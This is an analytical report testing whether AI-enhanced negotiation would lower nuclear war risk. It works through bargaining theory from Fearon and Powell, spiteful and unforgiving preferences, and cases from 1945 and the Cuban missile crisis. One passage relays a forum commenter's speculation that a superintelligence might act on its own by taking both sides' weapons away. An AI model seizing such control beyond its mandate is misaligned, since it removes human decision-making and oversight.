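# Whether AI-Enhanced Bargaining Would Make Nuclear War Less Likely

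## The argument, and the background it needs

AI-enhanced bargaining is the use of artificial intelligence to find, check, agree or enforce settlements between rivals. People who think about AI and war disagree about whether it would make nuclear war less likely. The hopeful answer rests on a short argument. Nuclear war is so destructive that, in any conflict that could lead to one, nearly everyone with power would prefer some other outcome. AI that helps the powerful get what they want, including by negotiating, should therefore take them to that other outcome and away from the war. (The powerful, here, are the people whose decisions can start or prevent a nuclear war, chiefly the leaders of nuclear-armed states.)

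The argument in this form comes from an exchange on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Nuclear war came up in the comments on *Dos Capital*, an essay about wealth that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published in early January 2026. The essay answers Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), which predicts that full automation will probably make wealth ever more unequal, until the descendants of today's most patient AI investors control the galaxies.

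One commenter there distinguished two kinds of alignment, or goals people might have when trying to make an AI behave as it should. Under a), "ethical alignment", the AI acts on what humans in general find moral, including fairness, and would refuse to create a society in which a few people own everything. Under b), the AI does what its user means, even when that differs from the user's literal words. It respects property, and it cares about reducing inequality only if its current user is outside the richest 1 percent. The commenter thought most billionaires would be more interested in b), and strongly suspected that building it would bring a high chance of nuclear war.

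A second commenter didn't see why, and expected any conflict with nuclear potential to have an outcome that "~all powerful people" would prefer to war, however far apart the two sides' wishes were. People have traditionally predicted that nuclear war would come not from malice but from incompetence or failed negotiations, and the commenter saw no reason why b) would make either more likely.

The first commenter replied that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) tends to make the contest winner-takes-all. A losing side that can still use its nuclear weapons may decide that a limited nuclear exchange is better than accepting the loss, and the exchange may not stay limited. But the commenter acknowledged that a superintelligence might find an easy counter, warn whoever was building it, or take both sides' weapons away.

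The AI in this exchange is loyal to its user. The second commenter's argument doesn't need it to be kind or fair, or to care about bystanders, so if the argument works, self-interest plus skill is enough to avoid the worst kind of war. That would be a striking result. But the second commenter asked only why such AI would lead *to* nuclear war. To get from there to the claim that it would make nuclear war *less* likely takes three premises:

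1. In any conflict that could lead to nuclear war there is a mutually preferred outcome, one that every party ranks above the war.
2. What stops the parties from reaching it is a failure that better bargaining can repair.
3. AI repairs such failures more than it creates new ones.

Therefore the risk of nuclear war falls.

This report tests the premises in turn. They are easy to confuse because most of the argument's appeal comes from premise 1, which supports very little by itself. A better outcome can exist without anyone being able to reach it. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road would both rather swerve than crash, but they may crash anyway.

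The winner-takes-all reply challenges either premise 1 or premise 2, depending on how one reads it. If the losers would rather fight a nuclear war than live under any terms the winner could offer, premise 1 is false in that case. If they would gladly take a tenth of the future but can't believe that the winner will still hand it over after gaining a decisive strategic advantage (a lead so large that no rival can resist or punish the one who holds it), premise 1 is fine and the problem is with premise 2. The commenter's wording suggests the first reading, but the second is the stronger objection because it doesn't require the losers to have strange preferences.

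Premise 3 is about the relative sizes of AI's effects on the risk of nuclear war, so listing ways in which AI helps won't settle it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1 percent, of which 0.8 points come from failed bargaining and 0.2 from accidents and false alarms. If AI halves the risk from failed bargaining to 0.4 points and triples the risk from accidents and false alarms to 0.6, the total is still 1 percent.

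### Deterrence

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation so painful that the attack isn't worth it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel (which has never officially confirmed having them). The agreements around these arsenals have weakened. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

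Deterrence often has a wider aim than stopping nuclear attacks. In a letter to the journal *Inference*, a former nuclear planner cites the British strategist Michael Quinlan's view that the goal is to deter all major war between advanced powers, nuclear or not. The relevant conflicts therefore include those that begin with conventional weapons. In May 2025, for example, India and Pakistan fought for days, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan.

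A first strike is a nuclear attack on a rival that has not yet used its own nuclear weapons, typically to destroy those weapons before the rival can launch them. A second strike is the retaliation. A state has second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Submarines are the classic means because an attacker can't target them without finding them. In *One Hundred Opinions on Nuclear War*, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish treats stealth as stabilising when it helps weapons survive a first strike and destabilising when it makes a first strike more workable.

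Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which both sides have enough second-strike capability to ruin each other. If state A strikes first, some of state B's weapons will survive no matter how A attacks, and B can use them to destroy A's cities. Striking first is therefore worse for A than leaving B alone. The same reasoning applies to B, and each side knows that the other can follow it. Neither gains by starting a war, even if they remain hostile.

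A threat of nuclear retaliation is easy to believe when a state's survival is at stake. But it is much harder to believe in a dispute over a border district, because carrying out the threat would probably destroy the state that made it.

Strategists also distinguish limited nuclear use (a few weapons, restricted targets, usually with the hope of halting a war on acceptable terms) from all-out use, in which a state fires much of its arsenal. Governments take limited use seriously. Perry World House quotes Elbridge Colby, the US Under Secretary of War for Policy, describing a focus on "rationally employable, limited options". Nobody knows whether limited use would stay limited. Ladish thinks that assuming it can't is dangerous, because the assumption could be self-fulfilling, but that assuming anyone could win is also destabilising.

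This distinction matters a lot for premise 1. Almost any settlement beats all-out war, but limited use is a gamble that a leader may think worth taking. Suppose a leader values the present peace at 0, a limited strike that works at +10, and all-out war at −1,000. Let q be the chance that the limited strike escalates to all-out war. Striking looks worthwhile only if 10(1 − q) − 1,000q is greater than 0, which requires q to be below about 1 percent. If the same leader is losing a winner-takes-all race, and peace without a deal is worth −500, the threshold for q rises to about 50 percent. All-out war is as bad as before, but the threshold rises because the alternative to fighting is worse. A defender of the argument will answer that the winner could offer terms worth far more than −500 to the loser, and that both sides would gain from them. That is true if the loser can count on getting those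 terms.

### How a nuclear war could start

A deliberate war, in the plainest sense, is one a state chooses because it expects to do better by fighting than by not. States also choose pre-emptive and preventive wars, but they do so out of fear. In a pre-emptive war, a state thinks an attack is coming within minutes or days and that striking first is better than being struck first. In a preventive war, a state fights now because it expects its rival to be stronger later, usually years later. The losers in the LessWrong reply, who fire while they still can, are close to the preventive case.

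An accidental war is one that nobody in authority set out to fight, and that starts from a false alarm, a technical fault or an unauthorised launch. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system wrongly signalled an American nuclear strike. Luckily, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Erin Dumbacher recalls the episode in a Foreign Affairs analysis, which Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* summarises in Bulgarian. Dumbacher worries that a deepfake, or a false alarm from an AI-supported intelligence platform, could persuade a leader that an attack is on its way.

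The argument applies poorly to accidents, because a pure false alarm doesn't involve a failed negotiation. AI might still help through better sensors or quicker contact between leaders, but not by improving bargaining. The second commenter named incompetence and the breakdown of negotiations as the traditional causes of nuclear war, and better bargaining addresses the breakdown much more directly than the incompetence.

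### What it means for everyone to prefer an outcome

All parties prefer an outcome to war if each, judging by its own aims, would rather have that outcome than the war. The outcome needn't be fair or anyone's favourite, and the parties needn't agree on why it is better than war. It may also be terrible for people without power, whose preferences aren't counted.

It is tempting to think that bitter rivals can have no such outcome, because they want opposite things. Usually they want opposite things about *something*. Take two states that both claim a province:

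| Outcome | A's ranking | B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A gets the whole province | 1st | 3rd |
| A and B divide it | 2nd | 2nd |
| B gets the whole province | 3rd | 1st |
| Nuclear war | 4th | 4th |

A and B have exactly opposed preferences over the province, but both rank nuclear war last, below even total defeat. Their preferences across the whole table would be exactly opposed only if B ranked the four outcomes in the reverse of A's order, which would make nuclear war B's favorite outcome.

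Real rankings may leave fewer settlements that both sides prefer to war. If A would rather fight than lose the whole province, war moves up to third place in A's column, and only two such settlements remain. The settlements that both sides prefer to war make up the bargaining range, and its width depends on what each side expects from a war and how much damage the war would do.

The second commenter's "~all" allows for exceptions. If one leader with a usable arsenal prefers war to everything on offer, it doesn't help much that the others would have settled.

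### What AI could do in a negotiation

AI could enter a negotiation in several roles:

- **Search:** an AI could go through far more combinations of terms than human negotiators can, looking for trades in which each side gives up what it values less.
- **Modelling the other side:** it could estimate from a rival's record and statements what the rival wants and what it would refuse.
- **Verification:** it could check whether a rival's claims are true and whether the rival is keeping an agreement, for instance by comparing satellite images with declared deployments.
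- **Mediation:** it could hear both sides in confidence and propose terms that neither would risk proposing first.
- **Enforcement:** it could carry out agreed penalties against a side that breaks the deal, if the parties gave it the means.

A state can use its own AI to search for trades and model its rival without anyone's permission. It will also learn from the same modelling how hard it can push. Verification, mediation and enforcement are harder to get from the loyal AI of option b), because they require the rival to trust the system or at least its findings. B has little reason to accept an AI inspector or judge that A built to serve A.

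## Why a costly war leaves a settlement both sides prefer

Premise 1 is that every conflict that could lead to nuclear war has an outcome both sides would prefer to war. Political scientists have an argument for something very close to this, and it applies to any war that is costly to both sides, nuclear or not.

Scholars used to explain a war by finding out what somebody wanted from it, such as territory or prestige. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how the field moved away from this. Such motives turned out to be common, yet most pairs of states never fight, including some with real conflicts of interest. Wanting a province also isn't by itself a reason to fight for it, because if both sides can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on that ending now and skip the war. Widely used textbooks now present war as a failure of bargaining, which leaves the question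 of why the bargaining failed.

Much of this argument goes back to the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon pointed out that "the war was worth it" explains less than it seems to. The victor may gain more than it loses by fighting, but both sides would have done better with the same final result and no war, so we still need to explain why they didn't agree on that result beforehand. Fearon showed that under fairly weak assumptions, there is always an agreement that both sides prefer to fighting. Many scholars had assumed that rational states can face a deadlock, in which no such agreement exists.

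### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, both claim a province. Let x be A's share, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (all of it), so B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole province. War also costs A c_A and B c_B, whoever wins. These costs are on the same scale as the province, so a cost of 0.2 is as bad as losing a fifth of it. For now, suppose each side values a share in proportion to its size.

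What A can expect from a war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A, or p − c_A. What B can expect is 1 − p − c_B. A therefore prefers a settlement to war if x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, which is the same as x being less than p + c_B. Both prefer any settlement that satisfies

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

The bargaining range is the set of settlements both sides prefer to war. Each end marks one side's reservation value, the least that side will accept instead of fighting. The range is as wide as the two sides' combined costs of war, c_A + c_B, so it can't be empty if war costs either side anything.

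Fearon illustrates this with two people bargaining over $100. They can agree on a split and keep the money, or each can pay $20 to go to war, with an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so neither should accept less. Any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting.

Changing the odds moves the range without narrowing it. If A's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, war is worth $60 to A and nothing to B, and the range runs from $60 to $100 for A. It is still $40 wide. A has become stronger and should get a better deal, but the two sides have as much reason as before to avoid the war. Lake and Wan make the general point that power affects who gains more from a settlement, and not how likely war is. (Power that is about to *change* is a different matter, because today's settlement may not suit tomorrow's stronger side.)

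The costs in the formula are relative to the stakes. Fearon notes that c_A would be large even in a war that did little damage, if A had little to gain from winning. The same bombing might therefore be a huge cost in a dispute over a sandbank but a modest one in a fight for national survival.

### What Fearon assumes

The result rests on three substantive assumptions.

There is a true probability that A would win, but the two sides may disagree about it. If each is certain of victory, each values the war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon replies that at most one of them can be right, and that rational leaders know this, so they should know that a mutually preferred split exists even when they can't identify it. This offers limited reassurance, since leaders have to act on the estimates they have.

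Still, only a large disagreement hides the range completely. Let r be B's own estimate of its chance of winning. By their own estimates, the two sides have a split that both would accept whenever their combined overconfidence, p + r − 1, is less than the combined cost of the war, c_A + c_B. In the $100 example the costs add up to 0.4, so two sides that each put their own chances at 65 percent (a combined overconfidence of 0.3) would still have a split that both would accept.

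**Neither side prefers risk.** Fearon assumes that each state likes a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Many people like the sure half more, which widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Suppose each side values money by its square root, so that $100 is only twice as good as $25. If war offers each side an even chance of winning $100, it is worth the same as a certain $25, and both sides prefer any split that gives each of them more than $25, *even if the war is free*. Leaders who prefer the gamble are harder to satisfy. Fearon compares them to compulsive gamblers, who can be expected to keep betting until they lose the state. He doubts that there have been many such leaders, though he thinks Hitler may have been one.

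**The issue is divisible.** If one side must get everything, as when two princes claim one throne, there may be no settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war between rational states but doubts that it often does. Disputes usually have several parts, so states can trade one part against another, and they can pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, give a much older example, in which Carthage avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents.

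States could also take turns holding what they are fighting over, or draw lots for it. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without a war. States are usually less flexible. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over who would be king of Spain, and Fearon says that doubtless nobody thought of having the candidates rule in alternate years. Such an arrangement would have broken too many conventions to work domestically. Nationalism has similarly made it harder for leaders to trade land than it was in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Fearon thinks the obstacle in such cases is usually domestic politics or something similar, rather than the nature of the thing in dispute.

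### Tossing a coin instead of fighting

Robert Powell, another political scientist, thinks Fearon conceded too much. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that there is an outcome both sides prefer to war even if the prize cannot be divided at all.

Powell treats war as a destructive way of deciding who gets a prize. Suppose A wins with probability p and the fighting destroys a share d of the prize's value. As a fraction of that original value, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If the two sides instead agree to draw lots with the same odds, nothing is destroyed, so the draw is worth p to A and 1 − p to B. Compared with fighting, A gains p − p(1 − d) = pd, and B gains (1 − p)d. Both gains are positive as long as each side has some chance of winning and war destroys something. For example, with even odds, d = 0.4 and a prize worth $100, each side can expect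 $30 on average from fighting and $50 from a coin toss.

A coin toss also gives leaders who like risk a settlement they prefer to war. (Powell credits Fearon with pointing this out in private correspondence.) Suppose that each side values a share x of the prize at x², so that half of it is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. With even odds and a war cost of 0.2, war is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each side. To match that with a sure share, each would need about 55 percent of the prize, and they can't both have it, so Fearon's range of sure splits is empty. But a coin toss for the whole prize is worth 0.5 to each of them, because it has the same odds as the war without the cost.

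This makes premise 1 much harder to attack. To refute it, an opponent can't just name something indivisible or a reckless leader, but must find a party that cares about more than who ends up with the prize and what the war destroys. A coin toss wouldn't satisfy someone who wants the rival to suffer, for instance. Baliga and Sjöström add that pride or ideology can rule out using a coin to settle a dispute, and that war would be an efficient outcome if there were no acceptable middle ground. Powell's algebra doesn't show that such people don't exist, because his model leaves them out.

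### When the war would be nuclear

Powell's formula fits nuclear war poorly in one respect, because it includes only damage to the prize in dispute. As long as d is below 1, p(1 − d) stays above zero, so A always prefers war to getting nothing. If each side is equally likely to win and the war would destroy 99 percent of the prize, A still holds out for half a percent of it. But a nuclear war over a province would also destroy both capitals, which are outside the dispute. Fearon's c_A and c_B can include that damage, and they have no upper limit.

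If c_A is greater than p, A's reservation value, p − c_A, is below zero, so A would rather give up the whole province than fight. If c_B is greater than 1 − p, the upper end of the range, p + c_B, is above 1, so B would also rather give up the whole province. If both conditions hold, the range covers the whole interval from 0 to 1. Suppose, for example, that A would win the war 70 percent of the time and that all-out war would cost each side fifty times the value of the province. The range would then run from −49.3 to 50.7, which includes every possible division of the province, even total concession by either side.

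Secure second-strike forces put both states in this position. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) describes them as letting each state make the cost of any conflict outweigh whatever its rival could gain. The two sides' combined overconfidence is at most 1, which occurs when both are certain of victory. If the costs add up to more than 1, both sides will therefore still see a settlement they prefer to war, however much they disagree about who would win. They can still fail to see one if they disagree about the costs. For example, a leader who believes that a first strike would destroy all of the rival's weapons no longer expects the war to cost fifty provinces.

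The usual exception is a threat to a state's existence. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, holds that no state would intentionally launch a strategic nuclear strike on a rival with a credible second-strike capability unless its own existence was at stake. In Fearon's terms, enormous stakes make c small again. The losers of the winner-takes-all AI race in the LessWrong exchange face such stakes, but there is still a range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose the weaker side values control of the future at ten times the cost of a nuclear war, so that c is 0.1, and thinks it has a 20 percent chance of winning if it fights now. War is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it, so it would fight if offered nothing but would accept anything above a tenth of the future. If the stronger side has the same costs, war is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to it, so it would give away up to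 0.3. Both sides prefer any deal that gives the weaker one between 10 and 30 percent, so on these numbers premise 1 is true even in the race.

Few wars between nuclear states would begin with an all-out nuclear exchange, though. Schram points out that such states could in theory fight a conventional war, and that the risk of unintended escalation is mainly what deters them. The expected cost of fighting is then roughly the cost of the conventional war plus the chance of escalation times the cost of a nuclear one. Suppose a conventional war would cost each side 0.05, nuclear war would cost each 50 as before, and the odds of winning are even. If the chance of escalation is 1 percent, the total cost is 0.55, and each side still prefers conceding everything to fighting. But if the chance is 0.1 percent, the cost is only 0.1, and both sides prefer a settlement to war only if the split is between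 0.4 and 0.6. So when leaders are confident that a war will stay conventional, the range of settlements they both prefer is about the same size as in any conventional dispute.

All of this treats each state as a single person who pays the costs of the war. Fearon says that leaders who enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens pay for it are very important in practice, but doesn't study them. The hopeful argument about AI can't leave them out, because it counts only the preferences of people with power. Powell's 2006 paper includes a model of a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it settles. Suppose that the state would win a war 80 percent of the time, that victory would make the faction safe, that a settlement would leave it with an even chance of losing power, and that whoever holds power keeps everything. If the war destroys less than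 about 44 percent of what is at stake, no division satisfies both the faction and the rival state. If it destroys 95 percent, the faction will settle for anything above 8 percent, because there would be so little left to rule. So this motive for war fades as the war gets more destructive. (Powell's model gives losing power a value of zero or more, however. A leader who expects to be killed after losing office might put it far below that.)

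### Who should concede

Extreme costs make premise 1 easy to satisfy but less informative. In the $100 example, the odds of war limit what each side can ask for. Neither can hold out for $80, because the other would rather fight. That limit disappears if both sides would rather give up everything than fight. A can demand the whole province, knowing that B would rather concede than fight a nuclear war, and B can do the same. Who gives way then depends on something other than who would win, such as which side will tolerate more risk of war.

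Using AI to find acceptable terms is useful when the range is narrow and the issues are complicated. But here both sides would prefer every possible division of the province to all-out nuclear war, so a search for acceptable divisions wouldn't rule any out. AI might still find trades that improve on the obvious compromises. However, each government would want a different division, and they would still need a reason to settle on one. Giving each of them a more skilful negotiator doesn't obviously provide that reason.

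### Existing is not the same as lasting

The coin toss also shows why two sides may be unable to secure an outcome they both prefer to war. Suppose the sides in the conventional example toss for the throne and A loses. Honouring the result would give A nothing, while going to war is still worth $30, so A fights. B would do the same if it lost. Both sides can foresee this, so neither has a reason to toss.

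Powell compares this to a contract dispute. If their chances are about the same either way, both parties will choose arbitration over an expensive lawsuit, but only if the arbitration is binding. If the loser can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway, arbitration achieves little. States have no court above them to enforce a ruling. Powell concludes that the bargaining range is never empty, and that indivisible prizes and risk-loving leaders matter because states may be unable to commit themselves to the deals inside it. He therefore classifies both as commitment problems.

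Some settlements hold without a court to enforce them. If the two sides split the $100 evenly, each has $50 and would get only $30 by fighting, so neither wants to break the deal. Baliga and Sjöström describe the general case, in which each side's share matches its military strength. Such a division is self-enforcing if both sides know the balance of power, that balance isn't about to shift, and neither side gains by striking first.

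If two nuclear-armed states settled a dispute over a province by coin toss, even the loser would rather accept the result than start an all-out war. The settlement could still fail, because the loser could keep its troops in the province and the winner wouldn't start an all-out nuclear war to remove them. The threat of such a war is too drastic to enforce most agreements.

Two sides can fail to find a settlement even when one exists that would last. Suppose war would cost B $10, but A believes it would cost B $20. B will then fight rather than accept less than $40. A thinks B would settle for a little over $30, so it demands $65, which would leave B with $35. B has said all along that it needs $40, but A has heard such claims before and thinks B is bluffing. B goes to war, although both sides would have preferred any split that gave A between $30 and $60.

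## Preferences that could rule out every settlement

A leader who has misjudged nothing can still choose war if, by that leader's own standards, war is better than every deal the rival could accept. Fearon's bargaining range largely excludes this case because it assumes each side cares only about its own share of the prize and its own costs. If some leaders care about other things, premise 1 may usually be true, but not always.

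*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) describes a family of "conflict-prone preferences". The paper is about future AI systems (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can), but its definitions fit people equally well. Extreme versions of these preferences leave no outcome that both sides prefer to conflict. Clifton and colleagues think these are quite unlikely on the face of it. Milder versions still make war more likely, because they leave the parties fewer settlements to find and less to gain from finding one.

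### Wanting the rival to suffer

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* as a terminal preference for frustrating what others want, which means wanting to frustrate them for its own sake. A leader who bombs a rival's factories to win a war isn't spiteful in this sense, but one who would go on bombing them after winning probably is.

Take Fearon's $100 again, with even odds and a war that costs each side $20, so that fighting leaves each with $30 on average. Suppose A counts every dollar that B ends up with as a loss of s dollars to itself. War is then worth 30 − 30s to A, and a split that gives A x dollars is worth x − s(100 − x). If s is 0.5, war is worth $15 to A, and A needs a little over $43 to prefer the split. B has no spite and still accepts anything above $30, so A can get up to $70. The range has shrunk from $40 to about $27. In general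 its width is

(c_A + c_B) / (1 + s),

which gets smaller as s rises but never reaches zero. B can offer A more, and A enjoys each extra dollar both for having it and because B doesn't.

If A and B are equally spiteful, the width is (c_A + c_B)(1 − s)/(1 + s), which reaches zero when s is 1. Each side then values a dollar lost by its rival as much as it dislikes losing a dollar itself, so a war that costs each of them $20 leaves neither worse off on balance. Peace offers no gain to share, and making the war more destructive doesn't help, because 1 − s is zero whatever the costs are.

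One-sided spite also becomes more dangerous when the war would be nuclear, because a spiteful leader counts the other side's destruction as a benefit, while most leaders would concede almost anything to avoid destruction on that scale. Suppose a province is worth 1 to each side, the odds are even, and all-out war would inflict a loss of 50 on each side. If s is the weight A puts on B's losses, war is worth −49.5 + 49.5s to A, while getting the whole province without a fight is worth 1. Once s passes about 1.02, A prefers war even if B would give up the whole province. If A's leader is sheltered in a bunker and feels only a tenth of the damage to A, so that c_A is 5, the threshold falls to about 0.11.

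B could still try to buy A off with more than the province. If s is 2 and both sides have the full costs of 50, A would want concessions worth about seventeen provinces, and B would in principle pay up to about fifty to avoid the war. Both sides therefore prefer some deals to war, though any of these deals might leave B with little power. Buying A off is impossible under pure spite, in which A acts only to minimise B's welfare. Anything B prefers to war is then by definition worse than war for A, so the bargaining range is empty and neither payments nor a coin toss can restore it.

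Pure spite is probably very rare, but a wish to punish is common. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked whether Americans have developed moral taboos against using nuclear weapons and killing noncombatants. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons*, respondents read a mock news article in which the United States imposed severe sanctions on Iran for violating the nuclear agreement, and Iran responded with an attack on an American aircraft carrier that killed 2,403 military personnel, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* reports that 59 percent of respondents backed a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians. Sagan and Valentino found that a majority put protecting American troops and achieving American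 war aims first, even if that meant killing millions of foreign civilians with nuclear weapons.

Some of this support may be spite. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* suggests that deep hatred of Iran might explain it, citing the reasons respondents gave in their own words. Support for the death penalty for murder, which earlier research had linked to vengefulness in war, also predicted support for the strike. But a respondent who wants to save American soldiers and gives no weight to Iranian civilians would also back the strike, with an s of zero. And since Iran has no nuclear weapons, respondents were not choosing a war that would destroy American cities. The surveys are therefore weak evidence that people would prefer a mutual nuclear war to a settlement, and much better evidence that public revulsion won't stop a leader from using a few nuclear weapons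 against a state that can't retaliate with its own.

### Demands that allow no compromise

Clifton and colleagues call an agent unforgiving if it would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything other than its preferred settlement. One unforgiving leader doesn't rule out every settlement. If A will accept only the whole province, and B would rather lose it than fight a nuclear war, then giving A the province is better for both than fighting. Premise 1 therefore still holds, although the only deal left is terrible for B.

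If two unforgiving leaders want different settlements, no settlement will satisfy both. Each acts as if committed to a demand that the other can't meet, although neither chose to make that commitment. Both might favor tossing a coin to decide whose settlement they adopt, if they think getting their way is much better than punishing the other and punishing is only slightly better than giving in. But the loser would then want to punish the winner, so the result wouldn't last.

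A taste for all-or-nothing gambles is less of a problem. It only narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, because a gambler would still prefer Powell's coin toss to the war.

Values that people refuse to trade are harder to classify. Clifton and colleagues give the example of two factions that both claim a holy site. They argue that if neither payments nor a lottery is possible, the war may not be costly in their sense, because there is no deal that both factions would prefer. A settlement is still possible if only one side holds the site sacred, since the other can give up its claim in exchange for something else. If both do, neither will accept payment, and they may consider even a coin toss a desecration.

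In August 1945, Japan's leaders were divided over something close to a sacred value. Surrender required the agreement of the Supreme War Direction Council, an inner cabinet of six men. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946), which drew on interviews with many of those involved, reports that after the Allies set out their terms in the Potsdam Declaration in July, none of the six objected to ending the war, but they disagreed about which terms to accept.

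On 9 August, three days after Hiroshima and hours after the Soviet Union declared war, Japan's Supreme War Council split three to three over the Potsdam Declaration. Prime Minister Suzuki, Foreign Minister Togo and Navy Minister Yonai would accept it if it left the Emperor's legal position unchanged. War Minister Anami and the two chiefs of staff also wanted no occupation of the homeland, and wanted Japan to disarm its own forces and try its own war criminals. News of the bombing of Nagasaki arrived during the meeting, according to the National WWII Museum, but the council remained deadlocked. Suzuki asked the Emperor to decide, and the Emperor sided with Togo.

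The American reply placed the Emperor under the authority of the Allied Supreme Commander. Admiral Toyoda, the navy's chief of staff, objected that the Japanese people believed the Emperor was a living god, with no earthly being above him. He and his army counterpart spent a night pressing Togo to ask Washington for a more exact answer. Togo refused because he thought the Americans would take the question as a rejection. On 14 August the three holdouts still wanted to fight on if they couldn't get a better answer, and the Emperor had to intervene again.

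This was not an empty range. Every member of the council had terms he would have accepted, and the gap between the two groups was fairly small. But two destroyed cities hadn't made the holdouts willing to accept whatever the Allies offered. (The destruction was all on one side and the United States had few bombs, so the case says less about a war in which both sides have large arsenals.)

Japan's surrender in 1945 also suggests that better negotiators would not always make terms clearer. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that the American wording was vague enough for Japanese readers to believe they could settle the Emperor's future themselves. An AI that removed the ambiguity by confirming the Emperor's subordination might have helped the holdouts. But the Archive also cites the historian Hasegawa's argument that an explicit promise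 of a constitutional monarchy would have weakened the military faction and might have brought surrender several days earlier.

### Leaders with little left to lose

A leader who bears none of the costs of a war has a c_A of zero. The bargaining range is then narrower but still exists, with a width equal to the rival's costs, c_B. The rival has a lot to lose from war, so it can offer a good deal and still do better than by fighting.

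A settlement is harder to reach when it would take away a leader's power or life. Suppose that staying in power is worth 1 to a leader, comfortable exile 0.4 and death 0, and that fighting on gives a 10 percent chance of staying in power and otherwise ends in death. War is then worth 0.1 to the leader, who will reject any deal that ends in execution, however good it is for the country. Exile is better than war if the chance that the host country later hands the leader over for execution is below 75 percent. An amnesty at home can also be better than war for the leader, unless a successor is too likely to cancel it.

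Without such an offer, the threat of nuclear war has little influence on a leader who expects to die either way, because the threat is to other people, whom the leader may not care about.

Hitler seems to have stopped caring about Germany's survival by March 1945. On 18 March Albert Speer, the armaments minister, sent him a memorandum predicting economic collapse in four to eight weeks and asking him to preserve what the population would need to live. The next day, in *Hitler's Order of March 19, 1945*, Hitler ordered the destruction of transport, communications, industry and supplies in Germany that the enemy might use. In a letter to Hitler on 29 March, Speer wrote that he had understood Hitler to say that if the war was lost the nation would be lost too, that the nation had proved the weaker one, and that there was no need to preserve even the basis for a primitive existence.

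Speer testified at his trial that Hitler had confused his own fate with that of the German people, according to a transcript published by the Nuremberg Trials Project. Speer was defending himself against war crimes charges and had strong reason to distance himself from Hitler, but he wrote his letter before Germany's defeat, and the order itself is not in doubt.

However, Hitler had not been offered safe exile, and nobody knows whether he would have accepted it. The Allies had demanded unconditional surrender since January 1943, and Shoji argues in *The Japanese Termination of War in WW II* that this demand made the war far harder to end. Still, the order suggests that a leader who has lost everything may put no value, or even a negative value, on his country's survival. The huge nuclear costs that make the bargaining range so wide fall mostly on the country, so for such a leader c_A could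 be close to zero or negative.

Personal danger doesn't always have this effect. In Tokyo, Togo argued for surrender, and the Allies later held him for trial as a war criminal.

### When one leader is enough

Better offers can therefore handle most of the exceptions to premise 1. Payments can satisfy a partly spiteful leader, a lottery can satisfy a gambler, and exile can satisfy a leader who fears execution. But better offers can't satisfy a purely spiteful leader, two leaders with irreconcilable demands, or a doomed leader whom nobody can credibly protect. A third party might pay for some of these offers, but a spiteful leader values a payment from the rival more, because it also hurts the rival.

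The LessWrong commenter's "~all" leaves room for a few exceptions, but one leader is enough to start a war. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine nuclear-armed states independently has a 2 percent chance of being led by someone who would prefer nuclear war to any available deal. The chance that at least one state has such a leader is then about 17 percent. That leader would still need a serious conflict and people willing to carry out the order.

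The Cuban missile crisis shows how much it matters who has the authority to launch. In *Fidel Castro's Letter* to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, sent on 26 October 1962, Castro predicted an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. If the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and that would be the moment "to eliminate this danger forever". Khrushchev replied on 30 October, in a letter collected in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), that Castro was proposing a first strike. He said it would start a thermonuclear world war in which Cuba would burn before anyone else. He preferred the deal he had just made, to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade.

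Castro thought Khrushchev had misread him. According to Alekseev's *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba* (1962), Castro said he had meant a strike only if the Americans attacked Cuba and Soviet people were dying alongside Cubans. Alekseev answered that Moscow had fully understood this condition and that even then there might be alternatives to a strike.

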